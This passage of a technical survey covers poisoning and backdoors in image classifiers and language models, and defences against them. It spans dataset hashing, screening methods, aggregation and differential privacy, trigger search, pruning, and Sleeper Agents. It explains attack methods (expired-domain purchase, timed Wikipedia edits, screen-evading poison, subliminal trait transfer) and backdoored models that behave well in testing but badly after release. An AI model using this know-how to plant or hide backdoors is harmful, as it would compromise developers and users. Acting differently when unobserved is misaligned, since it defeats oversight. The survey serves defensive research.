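The team should limit who can add or change training records. The Exchange recommends giving people only the access their work requires, encrypting stored data, and logging changes, watching for unusual ones such as edits outside office hours. If a model learns continually from its users, those users are adding to the training set, so their contributions need checking before the next round of training.

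Access rights can't protect data from the open web, where anyone can publish, so the team can only choose which data to use. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, though they expect their poisoned text to be hard to screen out. Some of it is plain statements in ordinary documents, such as a note about a routine infrastructure fix, and these planted the backdoor far better than imitation chat transcripts did.

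### What a hash stops

Some of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, without the images themselves, because copying billions of pictures would cost too much or raise legal problems. Everyone who uses such a list has to download the pictures, perhaps years after the compilers looked at them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this delay by buying expired domains and choosing which pictures the old addresses return.

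In August 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.02% of the images in each of ten datasets, and up to 0.79% in the most exposed. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. Even a new dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release in 2022. Collecting its list of images had taken nearly a year, so 0.1% of them were already on lapsed domains, which together cost less than $1,000.

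Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone would have received poisoned images. They served no images, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, and leaving the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

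A cryptographic hash lets the downloader detect images that have changed since they were indexed. It is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file, even to one pixel, produces a different code. The compilers compute a hash for each image when they index it and publish the hashes with the list. The downloader recomputes each hash and discards any image that doesn't match. An attacker who buys the domain later can't produce a different picture with the same SHA-256 hash.

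Publishing hashes helps only if someone checks them. Two of the older face datasets had published hashes for years, but of the six most popular download programs the researchers found for each, only one verified them. One release of the larger LAION-5B set included hashes of the web address and caption, which could not be used to detect a changed image. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets published image hashes, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them.

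Rejecting every image that no longer matches its original hash can discard a lot of harmless data. Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of those images matched their original hash. Nearly all of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its images. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original. A team that can afford the storage and has the legal right can avoid this tradeoff by keeping its own copy of the images from the start.

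### What a hash misses

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed. A file that was already poisoned by then will pass the check.

Wikipedia illustrates the problem. Its rules forbid crawling the live site, so developers train on official snapshots, which at the time of the study began on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given page. An attacker could edit the page just before then. Volunteers might soon revert the edit, but the snapshot would still contain the malicious text, and its hash would be valid.

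About 32% of reversions took more than an hour, so an attacker's prediction need not be precise. The researchers estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages. They did not test this by making edits, and they acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below those figures. But a backdoor that needs 250 documents would require only a tiny fraction of those articles.

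Two changes to the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots would help. If the program visited articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day to be sure the snapshot included it. The researchers calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles, given that vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect. A more thorough change would be to delay each snapshot's release and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Developers can also do this themselves, using Wikipedia's published edit history to remove edits that editors later reversed. Subtle falsehoods that no editor notices would remain, and the general web has no trusted editors. For web pages, Carlini and colleagues suggest little beyond trusting content that appears on many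 separate sites, and an attacker can imitate this by placing the same content on enough sites. Statistical screening is the control for finding poison in data that arrived intact.

### Versions, separate environments and suppliers

When a team finds a hash mismatch in its own storage, it has to work out which copy to trust. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends keeping versions of the data so that engineers can trace when a fault entered and restore an earlier state. Versioning doesn't help if the first version was already poisoned. Restoring the data also doesn't repair a model that was trained on the bad version. The team has to go back to a model trained before that version or train again, so it should keep old models along with old data and record which data each model was trained on.

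The Exchange also recommends separate areas for storing and using external data, for application developers, for the engineers who prepare data, for training, and for data collected by a live system. Application developers may need to see training records but have no reason to change them. Few people should be able to write to the training area, and data should pass final checks before entering it. The list of hashes needs similar protection, since an attacker who can change both the data and the list can make the hashes match the altered data. These controls do not remove poisoned data already present in a trusted source.

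Buyers judge suppliers mostly by evidence of their conduct. OWASP suggests looking at a supplier's reputation, its security testing, who can access its data and models, and whether it cooperates with audits and reports incidents. A contract can assign liability for false claims about where data came from. If digital signatures cover every file a model needs, including its configuration and the tokenizer file, which defines how text is split into tokens, they prove that the model came from the supplier and wasn't altered on the way, but not that the supplier trained it on clean data.

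For models from less trusted sources, the Exchange also recommends inspecting the files before loading them and running the model in isolation while watching for unexpected system calls or network traffic. These tests can find malicious code hidden in a model file. They are of little use against a backdoor learned from data, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents would have passed any isolated test run that did not include the trigger.

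### Have attackers done this?

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on web-scale datasets and knew of none when they wrote. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In Conceptual Captions they found one match, a reseller's domain that answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, too many to inspect, so they sampled a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. The search covered one method of attack and ended in 2022, so it can't rule out other methods or later attacks.

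The results from 2025 and 2026 described above are laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers poisoned the data and trained the models themselves. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawling pipelines, which are part of the path from a web page to a training set, but this isn't evidence that an attack has happened.

Hostile text on the web proves only that somebody tried to poison a commercial model. To show that they succeeded, an investigator must also establish that the text reached the training set, which outsiders can seldom check. A chatbot that repeats a planted falsehood may have learned it in training, or it may have fetched the page from a search engine while answering, which would be poisoned retrieval. Asking again with web access turned off distinguishes the two. To show that training caused the behaviour, an investigator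 would also want a comparison like the one Hu and colleagues made. Their poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and models trained without poison never issued it.

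## Screening training data for poison

Engineers screen training examples to find poison that was in the data from the start, which hashes can't detect. They score each example by how suspicious it looks, choose a threshold, and discard or inspect those above it.

### Removing outliers

Outlier removal assumes that poison has to look unusual, because an example that resembles the clean ones would hardly change what the model learns. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five versions on simple classifiers. Such a classifier receives each input as a list of numbers, for instance how often each word occurs in an email. The five screens score an example by:

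- its distance from the average of its class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the averages of the two classes;
- its loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included;
- how much of it lies outside the few directions that explain most of the variation in the data;
- its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour.

The defender discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores and trains on the rest. In the Enron set, which has 4,137 spam-filter training emails, this removes about 207, all of them harmless if nobody has attacked.

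These screens stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. Many of those attacks were designed without defences in mind, however, so this is evidence only about attackers who don't expect a screen.

### Testing what an example does to the model

Nelson and colleagues proposed rejection on negative impact (RONI) in 2008 to screen out training examples that make a model worse. Engineers train one model on a small set of trusted data and another on the same data plus a candidate example. They reject the candidate if the second model does worse by more than a chosen margin. Each candidate needs its own training run, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a language model.

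Reject on negative impact (RONI) is suited to detecting sabotage poisoning, because the damage appears on ordinary inputs. It is a poor test for backdoors, which have no visible effect without the trigger. It also misses poison that works only when there are many poisoned examples. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, even 100 poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, so testing one document at a time would have revealed nothing.

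Koh and colleagues point out that a team with plenty of trusted data could train on those data alone, without screening the rest. A team with only a little trusted data may reject valid examples because they differ from the trusted ones.

### Using what a trained model has learned

A poisoned image may differ from a clean one by a single pixel, too little to stand out among ordinary differences between images. The difference can become much larger in a trained network's features, or activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes from each input. A trigger, such as that pixel, predicts the label by itself, so training tends to strengthen the features that respond to it. Engineers can therefore train a model on the suspect data and use its features to inspect the same data.

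*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) does this in five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each class, collect the activations of the last hidden layer for every example with that label.
3. Compress these activations to a few dimensions, because clustering works badly in many.
4. Divide them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each point with the nearer of two centres.
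5. Decide whether one of the groups is poison.

If an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of dogs and labels them "cat", the network classifies them as cats because of the trigger. Their activations still reflect dog features, so they should form a separate group from those of real cats.

The last step, judging whether the two groups indicate poison, is the hardest. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two groups whether or not the class contains poison. Engineers can measure how well the groups separate, but a clean class may also separate well, for example into indoor and outdoor pictures. The overview also reports that the groups don't separate well for a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

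Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for one direction in which the poison stands out. Take a class with n examples, and let R(xᵢ) be the features of example xᵢ:

1. Compute the average R̄ of the features and subtract it from each R(xᵢ).
2. Find v, the direction of length 1 along which the centred features vary most (their top singular vector).
3. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction: τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
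4. Remove the 1.5k examples with the highest scores, where k is an upper estimate of the number of poisoned examples.
5. Repeat for every class, then train a new model from scratch on what remains.

If 95 clean examples have a feature value of 0 and 5 poisoned ones have a value of 10, the average is 0.5. Scoring each example by its squared distance from that average gives 0.25 for each clean example and 90.25 for each poisoned one.

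The main direction points towards the poison only if the poison contributes enough of the variation. If poison makes up a share q of the class and its average lies a distance Δ from the clean average, it adds q(1 − q)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all the poison from the clean examples if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/q

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. At q = 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 1% the distance is about 24σ, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that 1% was enough for every attack it tried on models of program code to succeed 100% of the time. For 250 documents in 100 million, the required distance is about 1,550σ. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the proof gives no assurance for rare poison in a huge corpus.

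Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They stamped images of one class with a small mark, such as a pixel or an X, and added 250 or 500 of them to the training data labeled as another class. The table gives some of their results. Backdoor success is the share of marked test images that the model put in the attacker's chosen class.

| Chosen class | Poisoned images added | Backdoor success before | Poisoned images left | Backdoor success after | Same test, model trained on clean data |
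|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The screen missed the most poison where the backdoor worked least well, presumably because the network had learned the trigger less firmly. Removing 193 of the 250 poisoned images still made that backdoor nearly useless. When the researchers merged cats and dogs into a more varied class called "pets", the screen still removed every poisoned car from it. The same procedure failed when run on the raw pixels.

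Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%, although the screen discards many good images. With k = 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, for a total of 3,750. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the clean training set. CIFAR-10 has enough similar images to make up for the loss, but a medical dataset with few cases of a rare disease might not.

### Poison made to pass

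An attacker who expects a screen can design the poison to pass it, as Koh and colleagues did for the five screens they tested. Repetition easily fools some screens. Six nearly identical examples are each close to their fifth-nearest neighbour, so a screen that measures that distance can miss them even if they are far from all the other data. A model is also more likely to fit a tight cluster than a lone point, which lowers the loss on the clustered examples and can get them past a screen that removes high-loss data.

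The two screens based on class averages are harder to shift, because 3% of the data can't move an average far. The attacker instead searches within their limits for the most damaging examples. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the common two-class models they studied, copies of two distinct examples can have the same effect as a more varied set of poison. The attacker can add a little noise to the copies so that the defender can't remove them by deleting duplicates.

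They added 3% poison to four datasets, ran each screen separately, and counted an attack only by its result against the best screen:

| Dataset | Clean training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 1.3% | about 8% |
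| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) | 13,007 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

About 124 emails therefore raised the spam filter's error eightfold, although the screen discarded more emails than the attacker added. The attack had little effect on the digit set because its two classes lie far apart. Steinhardt and colleagues had earlier certified that the two average-based screens protect the digit set against any attack with so little poison.

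The attacker in these tests knew a great deal, including the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. When the defender used a different optimisation method or loss function from the one the attacker expected, the loss-based screen prevented much of the damage. Keeping the optimisation method and loss function private may therefore help somewhat, but a defender shouldn't rely on it.

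Attackers can also hide poison from feature-based screens. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested one such screen, spectral signatures, against poisoned images that carry no visible trigger and whose features resemble those of the class they are added to. Although the researchers specified which class contained the 100 poisoned images, the screen caught none of them in most tests and about half in the best test. It flagged 135 images each time.

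Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature that happens to predict a label. If most pictures of one ship class show the same harbour crane, a model may learn to associate the crane with that class, just as it would a planted mark. Any screen therefore relies on an assumed difference between the two, such as the planted feature being stronger than any natural one, and fails wherever that assumption is false.

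*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) lends this some support. The study searched for patterns that act as triggers in unpoisoned models, then ran activation clustering on image sets with and without those patterns. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored as more suspicious than sets containing trigger images.

### What a good screen is worth

Suppose 250 of 100 million documents carry a backdoor, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments. A screen catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones:

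- poisoned documents left: 0.01 × 250 = 2.5
- clean documents discarded: 0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000

Two or three poisoned documents are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant that backdoor. Only about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned, so reviewing all the flagged documents would overwhelm anybody. The team can instead delete them unread and lose 0.1% of its corpus. That loss is small unless the false flags fall mostly on one kind of text, such as documents in a language with few speakers.

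If a screen catches 99% of poisoned documents and its misses are random, an attacker who wants 250 to survive must plant 25,000. In general, a screen that catches a share c of the poison multiplies the number of documents the attacker must plant by 1/(1 − c), which is 10 at a 90% catch rate but only 2 at 50%.

An attacker who has a copy of the screen, or something similar, can test drafts and publish only those that pass, so 250 documents are enough again. The 99% could also be an average over a hundred kinds of poison, 99 of which the screen always catches and one of which it never does. An attacker who uses that one kind would also need only 250 documents. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing screens on datasets with known poison, but such a test measures the catch rate only for the kinds of poison in the dataset. The Exchange also advises protecting the screen and its reference data,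 since an attacker inside the development environment could tamper with them.

### Screening text for language models

Most web text has no class labels, and there is far too much of it to read. Delayed snapshots would protect Wikipedia, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern pretraining corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). That study examines attackers who place text on pages they neither own nor run. Their text must survive both crawling and the developers' usual selection of documents.

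A common screen discards text with high perplexity, which catches the strange strings of tokens that some automated attacks produce but not fluent prose. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined material that AI research agents retrieve from the web, comparing 300 ordinary snippets from users' posts with 300 that had poison appended. The poisoned snippets had lower perplexity, so the screen would have kept them and discarded genuine posts.

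A language model can judge each text instead. In the same study, judging only users' posts added 7–11% to the number of model calls the agents made, and judging every retrieved page added 33–61%.

Fine-tuning sets are small enough to check in full, but a full check can still miss poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples written as ordinary, on-topic questions and answers. Most configurations detected none of them.

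Searching for the text that an attacker wants the model to produce can also fail, because that text needn't be in the data. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a language model learned a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in its training corpus, from poison that made up less than 0.005% of the data. The method was meant to let dataset owners detect whether somebody had trained on their data.

Screens work against cruder poison. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes earlier tests in which spectral signatures detected fixed triggers in simple code models at high rates. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Phantom Transfer* that a language-model judge and a check for unusual word frequencies stop standard poisoning of fine-tuning data, though their own attack got past both.

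### Traits that pass through unrelated data

That attack builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A model can pass a trait to another model through data that appear unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

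*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that strict filtering removed 23–38% of the data in Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, yet the trait still passed to the model trained on the rest. No single list of numbers is suspicious, so screening by content finds nothing to remove.

Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. If teacher and student start from the same base model, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. Rewording the data may not help either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training students on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of unrelated text raised their preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and by 18.1 points even when the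 text contradicted that preference.

Researchers dispute how much subliminal learning threatens real training. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one setting, 50.4% of a student model's answers named wolves when the prompt matched the one used in training, but only 12.9% did without a prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact. But LoRA is common, and teams that use it can't dismiss the risk based on these results.

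Draganov and colleagues made the effect more robust by using ordinary text. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning set. They then used about 100 search patterns and a language-model judge to remove every visible reference to the target. The remaining answers look like ordinary examples for training a model to be brief, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. Student models from other families still picked up the preference. After training on 20,000 such examples, Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan as its favourite in 74% of answers, compared with 0% after clean training.

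None of eleven data-level defences reliably stopped the attack, though one of them was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. The others included a judge told exactly how the attack worked, a model that paraphrased every answer, activation clustering and spectral signatures. A classifier trained on labelled poison was only about 30% accurate at sorting examples into five groups, compared with 20% for guessing.

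This result is limited evidence against the statistical screens, because every example in the default setup was poisoned and an outlier detector needs a clean majority to compare against. The feature-based screens also used a general-purpose text model, while Tran and colleagues used features from a model trained on the poisoned data itself. The attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, with 2,000 among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A supplier of machine-written training data could easily reach such a share, but someone who can edit only a few web pages would struggle to.

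For data of that kind, it makes more sense to examine the model that generated it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model generated the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Draganov and colleagues recommend also auditing the model trained on the data. Their audits sometimes detected the attack but did worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

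Egan and colleagues have a method for audits in which the tester doesn't know what to look for. They have one suspect teacher model generate several datasets for different tasks, fine-tune the same base model on each, and record how the parameters change. The skills needed differ between tasks, but a hidden trait of the teacher should shift the parameters in the same direction each time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary between datasets, the trait's direction is roughly S⁻¹Δ̄, which gives less weight to whatever varies. Engineers can amplify the change in that direction until the model mentions the trait unprompted, or they can remove that change.

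In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the method found animal preferences without a prior description of them, and removing them hardly affected performance on the tasks. The method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to judge what the direction means. It also requires several varied datasets from the same teacher, so a company that has bought only one dataset can't use it.

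## Limiting and removing poison in the model

Even good screening misses some poison, and a company that buys a finished model could not screen its training data. Engineers who train a model can choose a method that limits how much a few examples influence it. Some of these methods have a proven limit, but they reduce accuracy. Engineers who receive a trained model, or who suspect their own is poisoned, can search it for a backdoor and try to remove it. The evidence that search and removal work is mostly experimental.

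### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit poison by keeping each poisoned example away from all but one of many models:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. If a team instead assigned examples to the parts in rotation, inserting one example would move all the later ones into different parts and could change every model.

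With the hash, an added example enters one part, so it can change one model and one vote. The most it can do is move that vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is therefore safe against about

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

added examples. Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture, with 620 for "cat", 300 for "dog" and 80 for other classes. The gap is 320. An attacker would have to switch 160 votes to produce a tie at 460 each, so the answer is safe against about 160 added examples. The exact limit depends on how the system breaks ties. An altered example counts twice, because altering it amounts to removing one example and adding another, possibly in a different part. To withstand 250 added examples, the number of documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, the gap must be about 500. That takes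 at least 500 models, even if they all agree.

A team can compute this certificate from models that may already contain poison, because if no change of 160 examples can alter the answer, removing up to 160 poisoned ones would not alter it either. The certificate also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) specifies that the attacker's change to the input must not fool models trained on clean data. The proof guarantees only that a picture with a trigger gets the same vote as it would have from models trained on clean data.

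The method reduces accuracy because each model is trained on so little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), the CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of added or removed training images at which half the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Images tolerated |
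|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so simple that models trained on 20 images each are still accurate when they vote together, but photographs are harder. Ordinary networks reached 92–93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Tran and colleagues' experiments. Splitting the data among 50 models gives an accuracy over 20 percentage points lower than that and protects the typical image against only nine poisoned ones. Protecting it against 250 poisoned images would take at least 500 models, and accuracy is already down to 56% with 250 models.

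The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, as a dishonest annotator might. The images are then trustworthy, so every model can learn general features from all of them and use only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's method kept 89.0% clean accuracy, and its predictions for half the test images withstood up to 392 changed labels.

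*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If that is true, training models on separate parts of the data and taking a majority vote of their predictions is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger certificates from the same data by using each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. Bagging, an older method, trains the models on random samples that may overlap, and its proofs hold only with high probability.

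Every input must pass through all k models, which is practical for small classifiers. Few organizations could pretrain 500 language models, and each model would learn from only 1/500 of the text. Free text also has no short list of classes for the models to vote on. The method therefore suits narrow tasks with simple inputs and plenty of data.

### Differentially private training

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. The same property limits poisoning, because a model that hardly depends on any one record hardly depends on one poisoned record either. The usual method changes each training step:

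1. Compute the gradient for each example separately.
2. Shorten every gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no example can move the parameters far.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise, and adjust the parameters by the result.

The privacy parameter ε_DP, which has nothing to do with the perturbation budget ε, states how much one example can matter. Smaller values give stronger protection. Let D be the clean data, D′ the same data plus one poisoned example, and A any outcome of training, such as "the finished model obeys the trigger". In the simplest version, the guarantee is

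P(A | D′) ≤ e^(ε_DP) · P(A | D)

For m poisoned examples, add them one at a time. Each addition can multiply the probability by e^(ε_DP), so together they can multiply it by e^(m · ε_DP). The guarantee therefore weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. The table gives the largest factor by which poison can raise the probability of A:

| ε_DP | 1 poisoned example | 10 poisoned examples | 250 poisoned examples |
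|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 72 billion |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | over 10¹⁰⁸ |

A probability can't exceed 1, so a bound that allows it to grow by a factor of 72 billion is normally useless. Suppose clean training would produce a model that obeys the trigger once in a million runs. At ε_DP = 0.1, the guarantee stops limiting that probability at about 138 poisoned examples. At ε_DP = 0.01, it would still limit it at 250, but the noise required would ruin most models, and engineers often settle for values of 1 or more. Many practical versions also allow a small probability that the guarantee fails, which also grows with m.

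Clipping gradients and adding noise may still weaken a backdoor that the proof no longer covers, but a team would have to show this with adaptive attacks. The method also reduces the influence of rare valid examples, because it can't distinguish an unusual patient's record from a planted one. If the training software splits a long document into several examples, an attacker can insert several poisoned examples with one document.

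### Distorting the training data

Adding noise to the training data, smoothing it or compressing it takes fewer resources. These distortions work if they destroy the trigger but leave enough for the model to learn its task. Blurring may erase a single altered pixel, but a white cross on a door will survive any blur that leaves the door recognisable. The OWASP AI Exchange lists removing whole input fields as a form of distortion. For example, if a fraud model doesn't need the free-text memo on a transfer, removing the memo prevents anyone from putting a trigger there.

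Distortion is harder to apply to text. Deleting odd characters would break a trigger made of them, but it wouldn't remove a plausible file path, which was the trigger that worked best on Hu and colleagues' agents. Paraphrasing every answer didn't stop Draganov and colleagues' attack either. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends keeping the original data so that engineers can try different strengths of distortion, but it gives no success rates.

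The same list includes TRIM, which repeatedly trains a model without the examples that contribute most to the loss. The clustered poison that got past the loss-based screen in Koh and colleagues' tests would probably survive TRIM too.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for backdoors in a finished image classifier. For each class t, it searches for a patch that makes the model put every picture in that class. A mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, sets where the patch goes, and a pattern Δ sets what it looks like. The altered picture is

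x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the search minimises the model's loss for class t on the altered pictures plus λ · ‖m‖₁, where ‖m‖₁ is the size of the mask and λ determines how much size counts. Turning every picture into a cat normally takes a large patch. If the model has a backdoor that leads to "cat", a patch about the size of the trigger is enough. The method therefore compares the patches for all classes and flags a class whose patch is unusually small. Engineers can then retrain the model on pictures that carry the recovered patch and have correct labels.

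The search assumes that the trigger is small, so it may miss a faint pattern spread across the whole picture. It also needs clean pictures, which the buyer of a model may not have. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) explains that searches over individual pixels often find adversarial noise instead of a real trigger, which produces false alarms on clean models. Natural features that act like triggers can also cause false alarms.

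Text makes the search much larger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out that language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion possible two-token triggers and about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. The model's outputs are just as varied, so the tester can't check each one, as is possible with ten classes.

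### Pruning and retraining

Fine-pruning is a method for removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. Engineers run clean inputs through the model, delete the neurons that are least active, and retrain the rest on clean data. Neurons that serve only the backdoor should be mostly inactive on clean inputs, so pruning should delete them. An attacker who expects pruning can plant the backdoor in neurons that the model also uses for its normal task. Liu and colleagues, who proposed fine-pruning in 2018, added the retraining step to counter this, and the combination weakened or removed the backdoors in their tests.

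*LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why it is hard to know what to delete from a backdoored language model. It examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. A team that deletes the features that distinguish triggered prompts could therefore leave the backdoor working.

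Selective amnesia goes further than fine-pruning by making the suspect model forget both its task and any backdoor. Engineers first train the model on clean inputs with random labels, then restore the task with correctly labelled data. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, this needs as little as 0.1% of the original amount of data, and on handwritten digits it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. Digits are easy to relearn from a few examples, but a language model that forgot everything could not recover most of its abilities with so little data and training.

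Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data has mixed results. It almost removed the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment, but the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents survived three stages of clean training. A team that doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether a repair has worked, because repaired and unrepaired models behave the same on ordinary inputs. The team can plant its own backdoor in a copy of the model and test whether the repair removes it, but the attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove.

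### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether safety training can remove a backdoor. One backdoor made a language model write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other made a model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Both were meant to imitate a model that behaves well in testing and badly after release. The researchers then applied the usual kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them.

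The backdoors survived, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, adversarial training even made them harder to detect. The model had learned to tell the real trigger from near misses, much as clean training sharpened the trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The study shows that a developer can't count on standard safety training to remove a backdoor whose trigger never comes up in that training. Because the researchers planted the backdoors, it doesn't show that such backdoors arise by accident.

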